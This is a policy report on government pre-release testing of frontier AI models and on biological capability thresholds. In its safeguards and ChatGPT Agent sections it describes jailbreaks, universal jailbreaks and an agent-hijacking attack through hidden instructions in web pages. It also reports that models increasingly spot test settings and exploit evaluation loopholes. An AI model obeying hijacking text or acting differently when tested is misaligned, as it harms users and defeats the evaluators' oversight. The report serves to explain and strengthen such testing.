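# Government pre-release agreements for AI models with cyber and biological capabilities, and the safeguards attached to their release

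## Why governments test AI models before release

Pre-deployment evaluation means testing an AI model before its developer releases it to the public. Developers run these tests themselves, and since 2024 some have also let government bodies test their models, mainly to learn whether a model could help someone break into computer systems or make a biological weapon. Most of this government testing happens under voluntary written agreements. Developers have also added safeguards to their most capable models, and in a few cases they or a government have restricted who may use a model.

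A developer has good reasons to test carefully, but it also has a product to sell, and it usually lacks the classified knowledge of weapons and cyber operations needed to judge the most worrying answers. An outside check makes sense before release because release is hard to undo. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but users may already have done damage with it. It cannot recall an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters it has published, because anyone may have a copy and alter it.

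It is less clear how much a government should do based on such tests. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review written with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Testing models before release can provide some of that evidence sooner, which may be why the practice has survived a change of American president that ended much other AI policy.

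### Frontier models and dual-use abilities

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write an essay, debug a program and explain a chemistry paper. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the frontier by capability, with no fixed threshold for model size or the computing power used in training, and adds that the boundary shifts with the tools and permissions people give a model. This definition keeps up with the technology, but somebody has to decide which models meet it. It also leaves out older models, which can still do as much harm as they could before better ones appeared.

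A dual-use capability serves both legitimate and harmful ends. The term comes from export control. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, compares advanced AI with the sensors, lasers and aircraft electronics that states already control under the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on goods with both civilian and military uses.

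A shop owner who wants to repair weaknesses in the shop's payment page and a thief who wants to exploit them can ask a model the same question, and the correct answer is the same for both. In biology, a vaccine maker has to grow a virus in quantity, and so would a person who meant to spread it. In both fields, the wording of a question often gives little sign of whether the person asking means harm.

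Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and state-associated groups already use AI tools in cyber operations, according to AI companies' own security analyses. Concern about biological weapons comes mostly from tests. In 2025, several companies released models with additional safeguards because their testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. This is much weaker evidence than a finding that the models did help.

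This kind of help is called uplift, meaning how much a model adds to what a person could already do with other available tools. A model may give a lot of uplift if it can work out why a beginner's experiment keeps failing, but almost none if it only repeats a library textbook. Researchers try to measure uplift with human uplift studies, which *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes as evaluations in the style of a randomised controlled trial. They randomly assign participants to work with or without the model, then compare how far each group gets. The result depends heavily on what the comparison group may use and on who takes part, since the same model might greatly improve a novice's chances of success but only save an expert some time.

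### Safeguards and the ways around them

A safeguard is any measure that limits misuse of a model. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, restrict who can open an account, and monitor use for suspicious patterns. Many also add a classifier, a separate and usually smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Because the classifier is separate, a developer can adjust it without retraining the main model.

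A classifier can miss dangerous requests, and it can also block harmless ones, which are called false positives. When dangerous requests are rare, even an accurate classifier will produce many false positives. Suppose that 10 requests in a million are dangerous, and that a classifier catches 9 of them but wrongly blocks one in every thousand harmless requests. It will block about 1,009 requests, of which about 1,000 will be harmless. A developer can loosen the classifier to block fewer harmless requests, but it will then let more dangerous ones through.

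A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, for instance by disguising a forbidden question as part of a story. Most jailbreaks work on only some questions, but a universal jailbreak works on a whole class of harmful ones. The difference matters most in biology, where a person trying to make a weapon would need help with a long series of steps. Without a universal jailbreak, they might have to find a new trick for each step, and could give up or attract attention in the process.

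Red-teaming means attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find its weaknesses. The attackers may be the developer's staff, hired specialists, members of the public working for a reward, or government testers.

### Capability tests and safeguard tests

Government testers run capability tests to measure what a model can do without its safeguards, and safeguard tests to measure whether an attacker can bypass those safeguards.

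Safeguards can interfere with capability tests. If a model refuses to write an attack program, the tester doesn't learn whether it could have written one. For this reason, developers frequently give US government testers versions with reduced or removed safeguards, as *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains. The document comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the US Commerce Department that works on measurement and technical standards. Testing these versions shows roughly what a criminal could obtain by jailbreaking or stealing the model.

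In a safeguard test, the developer leaves all the model's safeguards on and testers try to get past them. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a comparison published by the research group FAR.AI, is an example from outside government. It covers offensive cybersecurity and weapons, including chemical and biological ones, and uses jailbreaks that anyone could easily find. Some systems resisted the types of attack the group tried, while others had many vulnerabilities, and several frontier models did not meet what the group considers a minimal standard. These weaknesses appeared even though, according to the same work, developers have put the most effort into safeguards against bioweapons and offensive cybersecurity.

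The result of a capability test or a safeguard test means little without the other. A model with little dangerous capability doesn't need elaborate safeguards, and a highly capable one may be acceptable to release if its safeguards are effective. Users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, so its assessment depends almost entirely on the capability test.

Both tests are also better at finding a problem than at showing that there is none. A tester who fails to draw out a dangerous skill may have asked badly, and a week without a successful jailbreak does not prove that the next week will be the same. Bengio and colleagues write that models have become more likely to distinguish test settings from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go undetected before release.

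### CAISI and UK AISI

The Biden administration announced the American testing body in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, days after President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI safety, and placed it inside NIST. President Trump rescinded that order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, but kept the institute. On 3 June 2025 his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). ARI's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) recorded the change the next day.

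In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick presented the renaming as a break with the past, complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The duties he set out were less of a break, since the centre would remain in NIST, make voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

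The third name came from a change in terminology. Morales (2026) reported in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* at the end of September 2026 that the president wanted agencies to stop saying "artificial intelligence". By 12 October, Reuters was calling the body the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The duties listed on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page match those of June 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". All three names refer to the same body, and CAISI is still the most convenient.

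CAISI cannot order a developer to hand over a model, repair a safeguard or postpone a release. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, compares it with the US road safety agency, which crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards. CAISI sees only the models that developers agree to show it, and its guidance is voluntary.

Some of that guidance is unfinished. On 24 November 2026 the centre asked for public comment, due by 22 February 2027, on a first draft about how to measure uplift, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Before that request, developers and governments had been making decisions about uplift for more than a year without an agreed official method.

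The British counterpart is the AI Security Institute, or UK AISI. The British government set it up in November 2023, the month of the international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and called it the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, according to Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks*. The American and British institutes have worked together under both their old and new names, and NIST lists a joint pre-deployment evaluation among the early results.

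### What a government can ask for

Access for testing is the least demanding request governments make of developers. Testers work with the model, and the public later receives the product the developer intended. CAISI's agreements provide for this access, as does Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026. The order asks developers to give the government a 30-day window to examine certain models before other trusted partners receive them. Participation is voluntary, and the Congressional Research Service notes that major developers may decline. It also warns that collecting sensitive details of many models in federal systems could make those systems a target.

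Testers who find a jailbreak may want the developer to tighten a classifier. That change would affect every user, so the developer has to weigh the risk from the jailbreak against more false positives. The American agreements leave that decision to the company. NIST describes them as "driving voluntary product improvements", so a developer can learn of a weakness and choose not to fix it.

Limiting who gets the model is the most drastic measure, because it can take a product off the market. Developers sometimes do this themselves, as Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, did in April 2026 when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. Governments can also impose a limit, and the Congressional Research Service cites the administration's decision to require Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. The Commerce Department ordered that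 suspension using export controls, a legal power that is separate from the testing agreements and that CAISI could not have used.

The two powers may still affect each other. A developer that expects test results to lead to a forced withdrawal has less reason to volunteer its next model for testing, though another might cooperate with testers in the hope of avoiding an order. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how such orders affect industry compliance.

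### Main events, August 2024 to December 2026

The dates of events in the 2026 Claude releases come from Epoch AI's June review of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's June announcement of Claude Fable 5 and Lawfare's October analysis of model licensing. The date for the European powers comes from an August report in The Next Web.

- **29 August 2024:** The US AI Safety Institute announces testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.
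- **November and December 2024:** The American and British institutes publish joint tests of one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model.
- **20 January 2025:** President Trump rescinds Executive Order 14110.
- **February 2025:** The British government renames its institute the AI Security Institute.
- **22 May 2025:** Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4 with additional safeguards against biological misuse.
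- **3 June 2025:** Lutnick renames the American institute CAISI.
- **April 2026:** Anthropic gives Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations only.
- **5 May 2026:** CAISI announces agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
- **2 June 2026:** President Trump signs Executive Order 14409.
- **9 June 2026:** Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5 for general use.
- **12 June 2026:** The Commerce Department forces Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.
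- **1 July 2026:** Both models return.
- **1 August 2026:** The deadline falls for the voluntary framework that Executive Order 14409 called for.
- **2 August 2026:** The European Commission gains powers to evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their sale.
- **September 2026:** President Trump asks leading AI companies to police themselves under a voluntary safety pact.
- **October 2026:** CAISI's third name comes into use.
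- **Early November 2026:** The Information reports that the administration refuses to release information on the framework.
- **24 November 2026:** CAISI publishes its draft on measuring uplift.
- **4 December 2026:** Bloomberg reports that the European Commission plans formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI.

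## The Commerce Department's testing agreements with five developers

Five developers have agreed to let CAISI test their models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The first two agreements were memoranda of understanding, which record what two parties intend to do. Jackson (2024) described them as "non-legally binding" in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. The government has not published the text of any of the five agreements, so most of what outsiders know comes from press releases, a set of slides and the minutes of one meeting.

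### From two agreements to five

CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, announced the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on 29 August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* linked them to President Biden's executive order on AI and to leading developers' voluntary commitments to his administration. President Trump rescinded the order less than five months after the announcement, but the testing continued.

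On 5 May 2026 NIST announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It added that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's instructions and America's AI Action Plan, the administration's policy of July 2025. The announcement did not name those partnerships, but a spokesperson confirmed to Axios that the ones with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing under updated memoranda (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026).

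It is hard to tell what changed in the renegotiation. In 2024 the institute wrote about safety risks and ways to reduce them, while the 2026 announcement is mostly about national security and also mentions "the state of international AI competition". A government interested in competition will want to know how good a model is at both ordinary and dangerous work. CAISI tests general skills in software engineering, reasoning and mathematics, according to slides NIST (2026) showed its advisory committee in March.

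Axios noted that the May announcement came a day after reports that the White House was considering pre-clearance of new models. The three companies had probably been negotiating for longer than a day, but the prospect of pre-clearance may have made voluntary testing more appealing to them.

No other developer seems to have announced an agreement by early December 2026, although one could have signed without saying so. It is also unclear how many developers had agreements before May, because the March slides list "3 MOUs with Frontier labs, UK AISI, GSA", which could mean three developers or three kinds of partner. (The GSA, or General Services Administration, handles much of the federal government's purchasing.) Anthropic, which had already signed an agreement, made further commitments on 30 June 2026, the day before its two withdrawn models returned.

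### What the agreements provide

The agreements chiefly give the Commerce Department access to major new models before and after their public release. Access before release lets testers find problems while the developer can still fix them or postpone the launch. Access after release is useful because developers keep changing their safeguards and connecting models to new tools. None of the published descriptions defines "major" or states a minimum testing period, so a developer might hand over a model a month before launch or only a few days before.

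NIST wrote that developers "frequently" supply a version with reduced or removed safeguards, so they may not do so every time. The NIST slides also mention a waiver of the developer's terms of service, which allows testers to jailbreak the model and probe it for security weaknesses. Without the waiver, a tester who tried to extract an attack program from the model could be violating those terms.

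NIST wrote that the agreements support classified testing. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) went slightly further, reporting that CAISI would test the three companies' models in classified environments. Weapons work needs such testing because a good test question can itself contain a secret, and an official cannot type that question into a company's ordinary website. The public descriptions do not explain whether developers copy their models onto government computers or connect them in some other way.

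Judging an answer about a pathogen or a reactor takes knowledge that a small standards office is unlikely to have on its own staff. In November 2024 the institute therefore set up the TRAINS Taskforce, short for Testing Risks of AI for National Security, which brings in experts from other agencies. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members:

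- the National Security Agency (NSA) and other parts of the Defense Department
- the Energy Department, along with ten national laboratories that belong to it
- the Homeland Security Department and its cybersecurity agency
- the National Institutes of Health

By May 2026 the taskforce had members from more than ten agencies. CAISI chairs it and provides the infrastructure that agencies such as the NSA and the Department of Energy use to test models, according to NIST's *Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology Minutes* (2026). The work covers nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber risks, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities.

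The NIST slides list passing findings to national security agencies "for use in their mission space" as one of the taskforce's goals. The NSA defends American networks and collects intelligence from foreign ones, so it could use a finding about a model's hacking skills for either purpose. A developer that signs an agreement probably has to accept that the government will use its test results for purposes other than making its product safer.

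The developer gets feedback in return. In 2024 the institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to Anthropic and OpenAI. The March slides describe confidentially sharing results, which developers can use to improve their safeguards and evaluators can use to improve their methods.

The agreements also provide for joint research on how to measure and reduce risks. CAISI has separate research and data agreements with organisations other than the five developers, which give it access to private tests. One of these partners is Scale AI, which builds evaluations. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) described the first result of that work, a set of 600 chemistry questions called DualChem that have both harmless and harmful applications. The government chose the subject.

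Scale tested about 30 frontier models on DualChem. They typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. Models usually answered even when they recognised a question as potentially dual-use, and they were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low. Scale keeps the questions private because a model trained on them would get a misleadingly high score. CAISI could test an unreleased model it received under a testing agreement on the same questions and compare the results with those of the 30 models.

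### What the published descriptions leave out

As publicly described, the agreements do not let CAISI block a release. They also set no pass mark, do not require results to be published, and include no penalty for a developer that withholds a model from testing or ignores a warning. The full texts might contain more, but a penalty is unlikely because the agreements are not legally binding.

Without a pass mark, CAISI and a developer can agree on what a model did in a test and still disagree about whether the developer should release it. Setting one would have been difficult in 2024, or even in early 2026, before CAISI published its draft on measuring uplift.

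The lack of a duty to publish has had more visible effects. The American and British institutes published joint reports on one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model in late 2024, but much of what the public knows about CAISI's later tests of American models comes from the developers. They often include the results in a system card, a document they write to describe a new model and the tests it went through, and they decide how much detail to give. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, for example, has separate sections on the cyber evaluations by CAISI and UK AISI.

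CAISI has been more open about Chinese models, which it can test without an agreement when their developers publish the weights. The Chinese company Z.ai placed the coding ability of its open-weight model GLM-5.2 roughly between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. In a published assessment, CAISI found the model significantly weaker than the older Claude Opus 4.6 on a software engineering test that CAISI had written itself. Such reports let readers check a developer's claims directly, which readers of a system card for an American model can rarely do. By August 2026, CAISI had stopped publishing its reports.

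### One evaluation from access to repair

The most detailed public account of a CAISI test is OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), which describes a July 2025 security test of ChatGPT Agent. This OpenAI product can operate a computer and use websites on a person's behalf. The test covered the security of the whole product, not whether a model can help to build a weapon, but it shows how access under an agreement can lead to a fix.

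OpenAI first gave CAISI early access, which the testers used to learn how the system's parts worked together. After the release, they attacked the product itself and found two new security flaws. They initially thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because of the product's other protections.

The testers then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page, so that the agent follows them. CAISI had already published experiments on this kind of attack in January 2025, using a replica of Google's office software filled with thousands of realistic files, according to the NIST slides.

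The combined attack got past OpenAI's protections about half the time. In some circumstances, an attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using for that session and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI used ChatGPT Agent to help find the flaws and reported them to OpenAI immediately. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

OpenAI had an obvious interest in presenting this as a success. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms that CAISI's research led to security improvements at both companies, but refers readers to the companies' blog posts for the details. Still, a company has little reason to invent an attack by government testers that worked half the time. The timing makes this less of a success, since CAISI had access before release but found the flaws afterwards, when people could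 already use the product.

OpenAI's work with UK AISI, described in the same post, was longer and covered safeguards against biological misuse. It began in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The testers looked for universal jailbreaks, OpenAI strengthened its safeguards in response, and the testers tried again. The two teams met about once a week. OpenAI gave the testers prototypes of its safeguards, models with some protections removed, and its internal policy on biological misuse. They could also read the reasoning of the AI systems that monitored conversations, and OpenAI turned off the mechanism that would have banned their accounts.

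UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded by changing the product and retraining parts of its classifiers. It also closed gaps that let harmful material enter or leave without triggering moderation. By the end, OpenAI wrote, developing a universal jailbreak of the full system took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags, so the company would probably ban a real attacker before the attack was ready. This was an improvement, but universal jailbreaks were still possible, and the protection depended partly on OpenAI acting on its own alerts. Both institutes have also tested Anthropic's biology classifiers.

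In a later British test, GPT-5.5 was among the strongest models that UK AISI had tested on cyber tasks and the second to complete one of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks from start to finish, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. When the institute tested the model's safeguards, its researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, the technology news site The Decoder reported.

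OpenAI updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept UK AISI from verifying how well the final version worked, so nobody outside OpenAI could confirm that the fixes were good enough. An agreement that required a final retest before release would have dealt with this, though it might have caused a delay.

### More than 40 evaluations

In the May 2026 announcement, NIST wrote that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. That is about two a month if CAISI began counting with the first agreements.

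NIST did not say how many of the 40 evaluations were tests before release, assessments after release or other research, the three kinds of work it listed just before giving the number. One model could account for several evaluations if CAISI tested its cyber skills, then its biology skills, then a revised version. NIST also did not say whether the count includes Chinese models, or how it divides among the American developers.

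Evaluations also vary in how much work they involve. Some of CAISI's tests are automated, while the attack on ChatGPT Agent took ingenuity and a team of specialists. CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to an Associated Press report on ABC News, so it probably cannot give every model that much attention. Most importantly, NIST did not say how many evaluations found a serious problem or how many led a developer to change or delay a release.

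### The argument over voluntary agreements

Supporters of voluntary agreements can point first to speed. The institute signed its first two agreements within a year of its creation, without waiting for Congress. CAISI could renegotiate them when its priorities changed. A law passed in 2024 might have fixed the definition of a frontier model or the list of required tests, and both would probably have needed revision by 2026.

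The second argument for voluntary agreements is that they can produce closer cooperation than a law can. A law can order a company to hand over a model by a certain date, but it is harder to write one that gets its engineers to meet testers every week and build special versions for them, as OpenAI did for UK AISI. Developers may also be franker about a weakness when they expect a confidential conversation instead of a fine. OpenAI argues that such continuing work can be more valuable than a single pre-launch test, and its two examples support that view.

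The most basic objection is that developers can decline to take part. A company that expects an embarrassing result has the strongest reason to decline and most needs an outside test. The Congressional Research Service points out that the 2024 agreements did not include every frontier developer or provide for public transparency. More developers have since signed, but the published terms still do not require CAISI to release its findings.

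The same briefing warns that voluntary review under Executive Order 14409 could leave gaps if the government defines the covered models too narrowly or has too little time to examine them. These warnings also apply to the testing agreements, which have no public definition of a major model and no public minimum period for testing. The briefing also expects companies that take part in the order's framework to face more probing questions about their models' design, training data and red-teaming results, while competitors that stay out avoid those questions.

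Some confidentiality is necessary, because a full report on a working jailbreak would help attackers, and classified test questions have to stay secret. But CAISI could publish the date of a test, the areas it covered and whether the developer fixed the main problems without revealing much sensitive information. Without at least these details, the public cannot tell a demanding evaluation from a brief one.

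Voluntary cooperation also depends on trust in the testers, and CAISI's leadership has been unstable. Its director lost the job within days of starting in April 2026, and his successor resigned after a few months, according to ABC News. In October Reuters, citing The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. Some critics fear that political pressure could alter or mute the centre's findings, while others think that being closer to the president could bring it more influence and money. A legal duty to submit models would not solve this problem, because a weak or politically dependent office could also run compulsory tests badly.

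Congress has proposals for a firmer approach. The Congressional Research Service mentions a 2025 bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, that would require evaluation of certain models before deployment, and a 2026 discussion draft that covers transparency and security testing. A fairly modest law could require developers to offer their most capable models for testing and to disclose that the test took place, while leaving the deeper technical work to voluntary agreements.

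The case for going at least that far is fairly strong, because in most of the documented successes the developer and the government wanted the same thing. OpenAI, for example, had good reason to stop strangers from taking over its customers' sessions. The published accounts do not show what happens when CAISI finds a danger that the developer could remove only by giving up a launch or a profitable feature.

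## Deciding when a model needs biological safeguards

No American agency has set the point at which an AI model needs safeguards against biological misuse. Executive Order 14409 focuses on cyber capability, and CAISI's advice on measuring uplift is still a draft. Developers therefore set their own thresholds and decide whether their models have reached them. Anthropic has explained these decisions for successive Claude models since May 2025.

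### The precaution taken with Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter safeguards than any earlier Claude model, although it had not established that the model needed them. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for catastrophic risks, requires more protection when a model reaches a capability threshold or when the company cannot yet show that the model is far enough below it. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* says the company had found that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need the stricter safeguards, but had warned that a later one might.

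The tests of Claude Opus 4 included uplift trials, expert red-teaming and several virology exercises, according to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025). The results were inconclusive, and Anthropic later wrote that, because the model had improved, the company could no longer confidently rule out uplift to people with basic scientific training.

The stricter level, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), is meant to withstand sophisticated non-state attackers. Anthropic added classifiers to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and offered rewards to people who found ways around them. It aimed these measures at long chains of assistance rather than single facts that anyone can look up. It also put more than 100 security controls around the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief who copied them could run the model without any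 safeguards. One control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the files are very large, this limit gives the company time to notice a theft.

Anthropic wrote that it might relax these protections if it later concluded that Claude Opus 4 was below the threshold. Sixteen months later, it was still applying similar protections to new models and writing that nobody could say "with full confidence" whether a model had passed the threshold.

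### Known weapons and novel weapons

Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. The wording below comes from its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same underlying model. Fable is for general use, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users.

A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use existing types of weapons that could cause a catastrophe. A model reaches CB-2, which concerns novel weapons, if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit.

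For a model at CB-1, Anthropic uses real-time classifiers, controls over who may be exempt from them, rewards for reporting jailbreaks, threat intelligence, plans for responding quickly to new jailbreaks, and protection against theft of the weights. The card's chapter on these risks lists no separate safeguards for CB-2. Since Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, however, Anthropic has put extra restrictions on dual-use biology research in its strongest models, while maintaining that none of them is at CB-2. Claude Opus 5, a weaker model that Anthropic also placed at CB-1, does not have these restrictions. In practice, there is now a level between the two thresholds, and no published test determines which models belong in it.

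OpenAI's thresholds are similar to Anthropic's. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model is "High" if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. It is "Critical" if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could carry out the work through connected equipment without a human. Anthropic's wording has no direct counterpart to the criterion about working without a human. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology while acknowledging that it had no definite evidence that the model could give novices this help, much as Anthropic had done two months earlier.

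OpenAI and Anthropic also test their models on similar biological tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), on a model for life science research, describes tests of virology troubleshooting and of predicting whether altered virus shells of a kind used in gene therapy will assemble properly. Both companies make access depend partly on trust in the user.

### Tests made of questions

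The easiest evidence to gather comes from giving a model a fixed set of problems and scoring its answers. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory work that include images, while human experts averaged 0.221. On two longer tasks about planning work with viruses, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. In another test, the model had to design DNA that would get past the screening at companies that make DNA to order. It met all the criteria for only one of ten viruses.

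Anthropic concluded that the model "may cross" CB-1. The company plans to drop the DNA test because it doubts that a high score would mean the designs worked biologically. That doubt applies to some degree to all such tests. An exam score more than double the experts' average clearly reflects extensive knowledge, but it doesn't show whether a beginner could act on the model's answers in a laboratory.

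DualChem, the chemistry benchmark that Scale AI developed with CAISI and published on 28 October 2026, tests models on questions that experts wrote to be ambiguous. According to Scale, earlier tests mostly used openly harmful requests, which a model can learn to recognise. DualChem's questions, which reviewers with doctorates checked, cover the design of molecules, procedures for making them and the handling of information. FedScoop reported that the models often disagreed with the experts about how serious a question was. This suggests that a developer cannot rely entirely on the main model's judgement to decide when to refuse.

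Madhu Sehwag, Scale's research lead, said the team also wanted to know how much uplift a novice could get. DualChem measures this only indirectly, since no novices take part. The models got about half the questions wrong, and while an expert could discard the wrong answers and benefit from the rest, a beginner who can't tell which answers are wrong may be worse off than with a textbook.

### Trials with novices

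*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) describes a human uplift study run in a real laboratory between June and August 2025. Researchers randomly assigned 153 novices either to use AI models or to rely on the internet, then had them attempt five tasks that together resemble part of the work of producing a virus. The two groups began with similarly little laboratory experience, averaging 4.3 and 4.6 on a 30-point scale.

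AI made no significant difference to the main result. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core set of tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). With so few successes, the study would probably not have detected even a true doubling of the completion rate.

The secondary results lean slightly the other way, with the AI group doing better on four of the five tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without AI. That difference was just short of statistical significance. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), so the data are consistent with AI modestly hindering participants as well as with it helping them a lot. Participants with AI also tended to complete more of the steps in each task.

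The trial is good evidence that the AI models of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers. It is weak evidence about later models, because Anthropic has since released several generations of Claude and people have had another year to learn how to use such systems. The results came out about six months after the experiment ended, so even if the trial were repeated promptly, developers would have replaced the tested models by the time the results were published.

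A second trial published the same month found a large effect, but on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered questions and wrote code with either AI or ordinary internet access. AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, roughly a fourfold increase in the odds of a correct answer. On one coding task, the average score was 0.167 without AI and 0.778 with it. Only a long written virology exercise showed no gain; the AI group scored 0.534 and the other group 0.582.

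The results of the two trials are reasonably consistent. AI can supply knowledge and code to someone who lacks both, which helps most when the task only requires an answer. In a laboratory, the person still has to handle the material, notice when something has gone wrong and describe the problem accurately to the model. A newer model that interprets photographs more accurately, or generates better questions for the user, might overcome some of these difficulties. No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared by early December.

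### Why Claude Opus 5.5 counts as CB-1

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) describes only modest differences from Mythos 5.1 in biology and chemistry, and several of the same failings that kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic therefore gave Opus 5.5 the same classification, along with the extra restrictions on research biology. It published no new proof that Opus 5.5 could help a beginner make a weapon, but it had already treated weaker models as having that ability, and it had no result that would justify treating a stronger one more leniently.

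This is a sensible way to avoid repeating a laborious argument at every release. It also means much of the reasoning still depends on the original uncertainty about Claude Opus 4. If later evidence showed that the 2025 models gave beginners little help, Anthropic would have to show separately that the current ones give more.

### Why Claude Mythos 5.2 does not count as CB-2

Since June 2026, the higher threshold has been the harder one to judge. Anthropic concluded that month that Mythos 5 had not crossed it, but described this as "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It added that, without its safeguards, the model could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors.

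A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had changed the CB-2 threshold from significantly helping threat actors in general to substituting for scarce experts. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, called the new threshold strictly harder to reach and rejected the company's description of the change as a clarification. He also disputed the new threshold's assumption that a lack of elite specialists is the only obstacle that matters. By August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed the change as an "updated threshold". The company's own description of Mythos 5 comes close to placing that model above the older threshold.

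The automated tests for CB-2 no longer give much reassurance. In one, a model studies measurements of RNA sequences, predicts how other sequences will score and proposes better ones. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, gave the same problem to 57 people from the top of the field's American job market. Mythos 5.1 made better predictions than 90% of them. The data are unpublished, so the model could not have memorised the answers. Anthropic calls such skills necessary but insufficient for designing a weapon, and relies mainly on human judges to assess the rest.

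Those judges red-teamed the model by trying to plan catastrophic attacks with it, then rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook) to 4 (insights only a world-leading expert could offer). None of the judges gave it a 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning that the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0.

The judges found that Mythos 5.1 rarely produced new ideas and tended to repeat the same design however they asked. It went along with weak plans until someone challenged it. Some of its quantities were wrong by a factor of ten or turned out to be guesses. Experts caught these errors, but people without expertise often carried them forward. This is fairly strong evidence that the model could not yet replace an expert.

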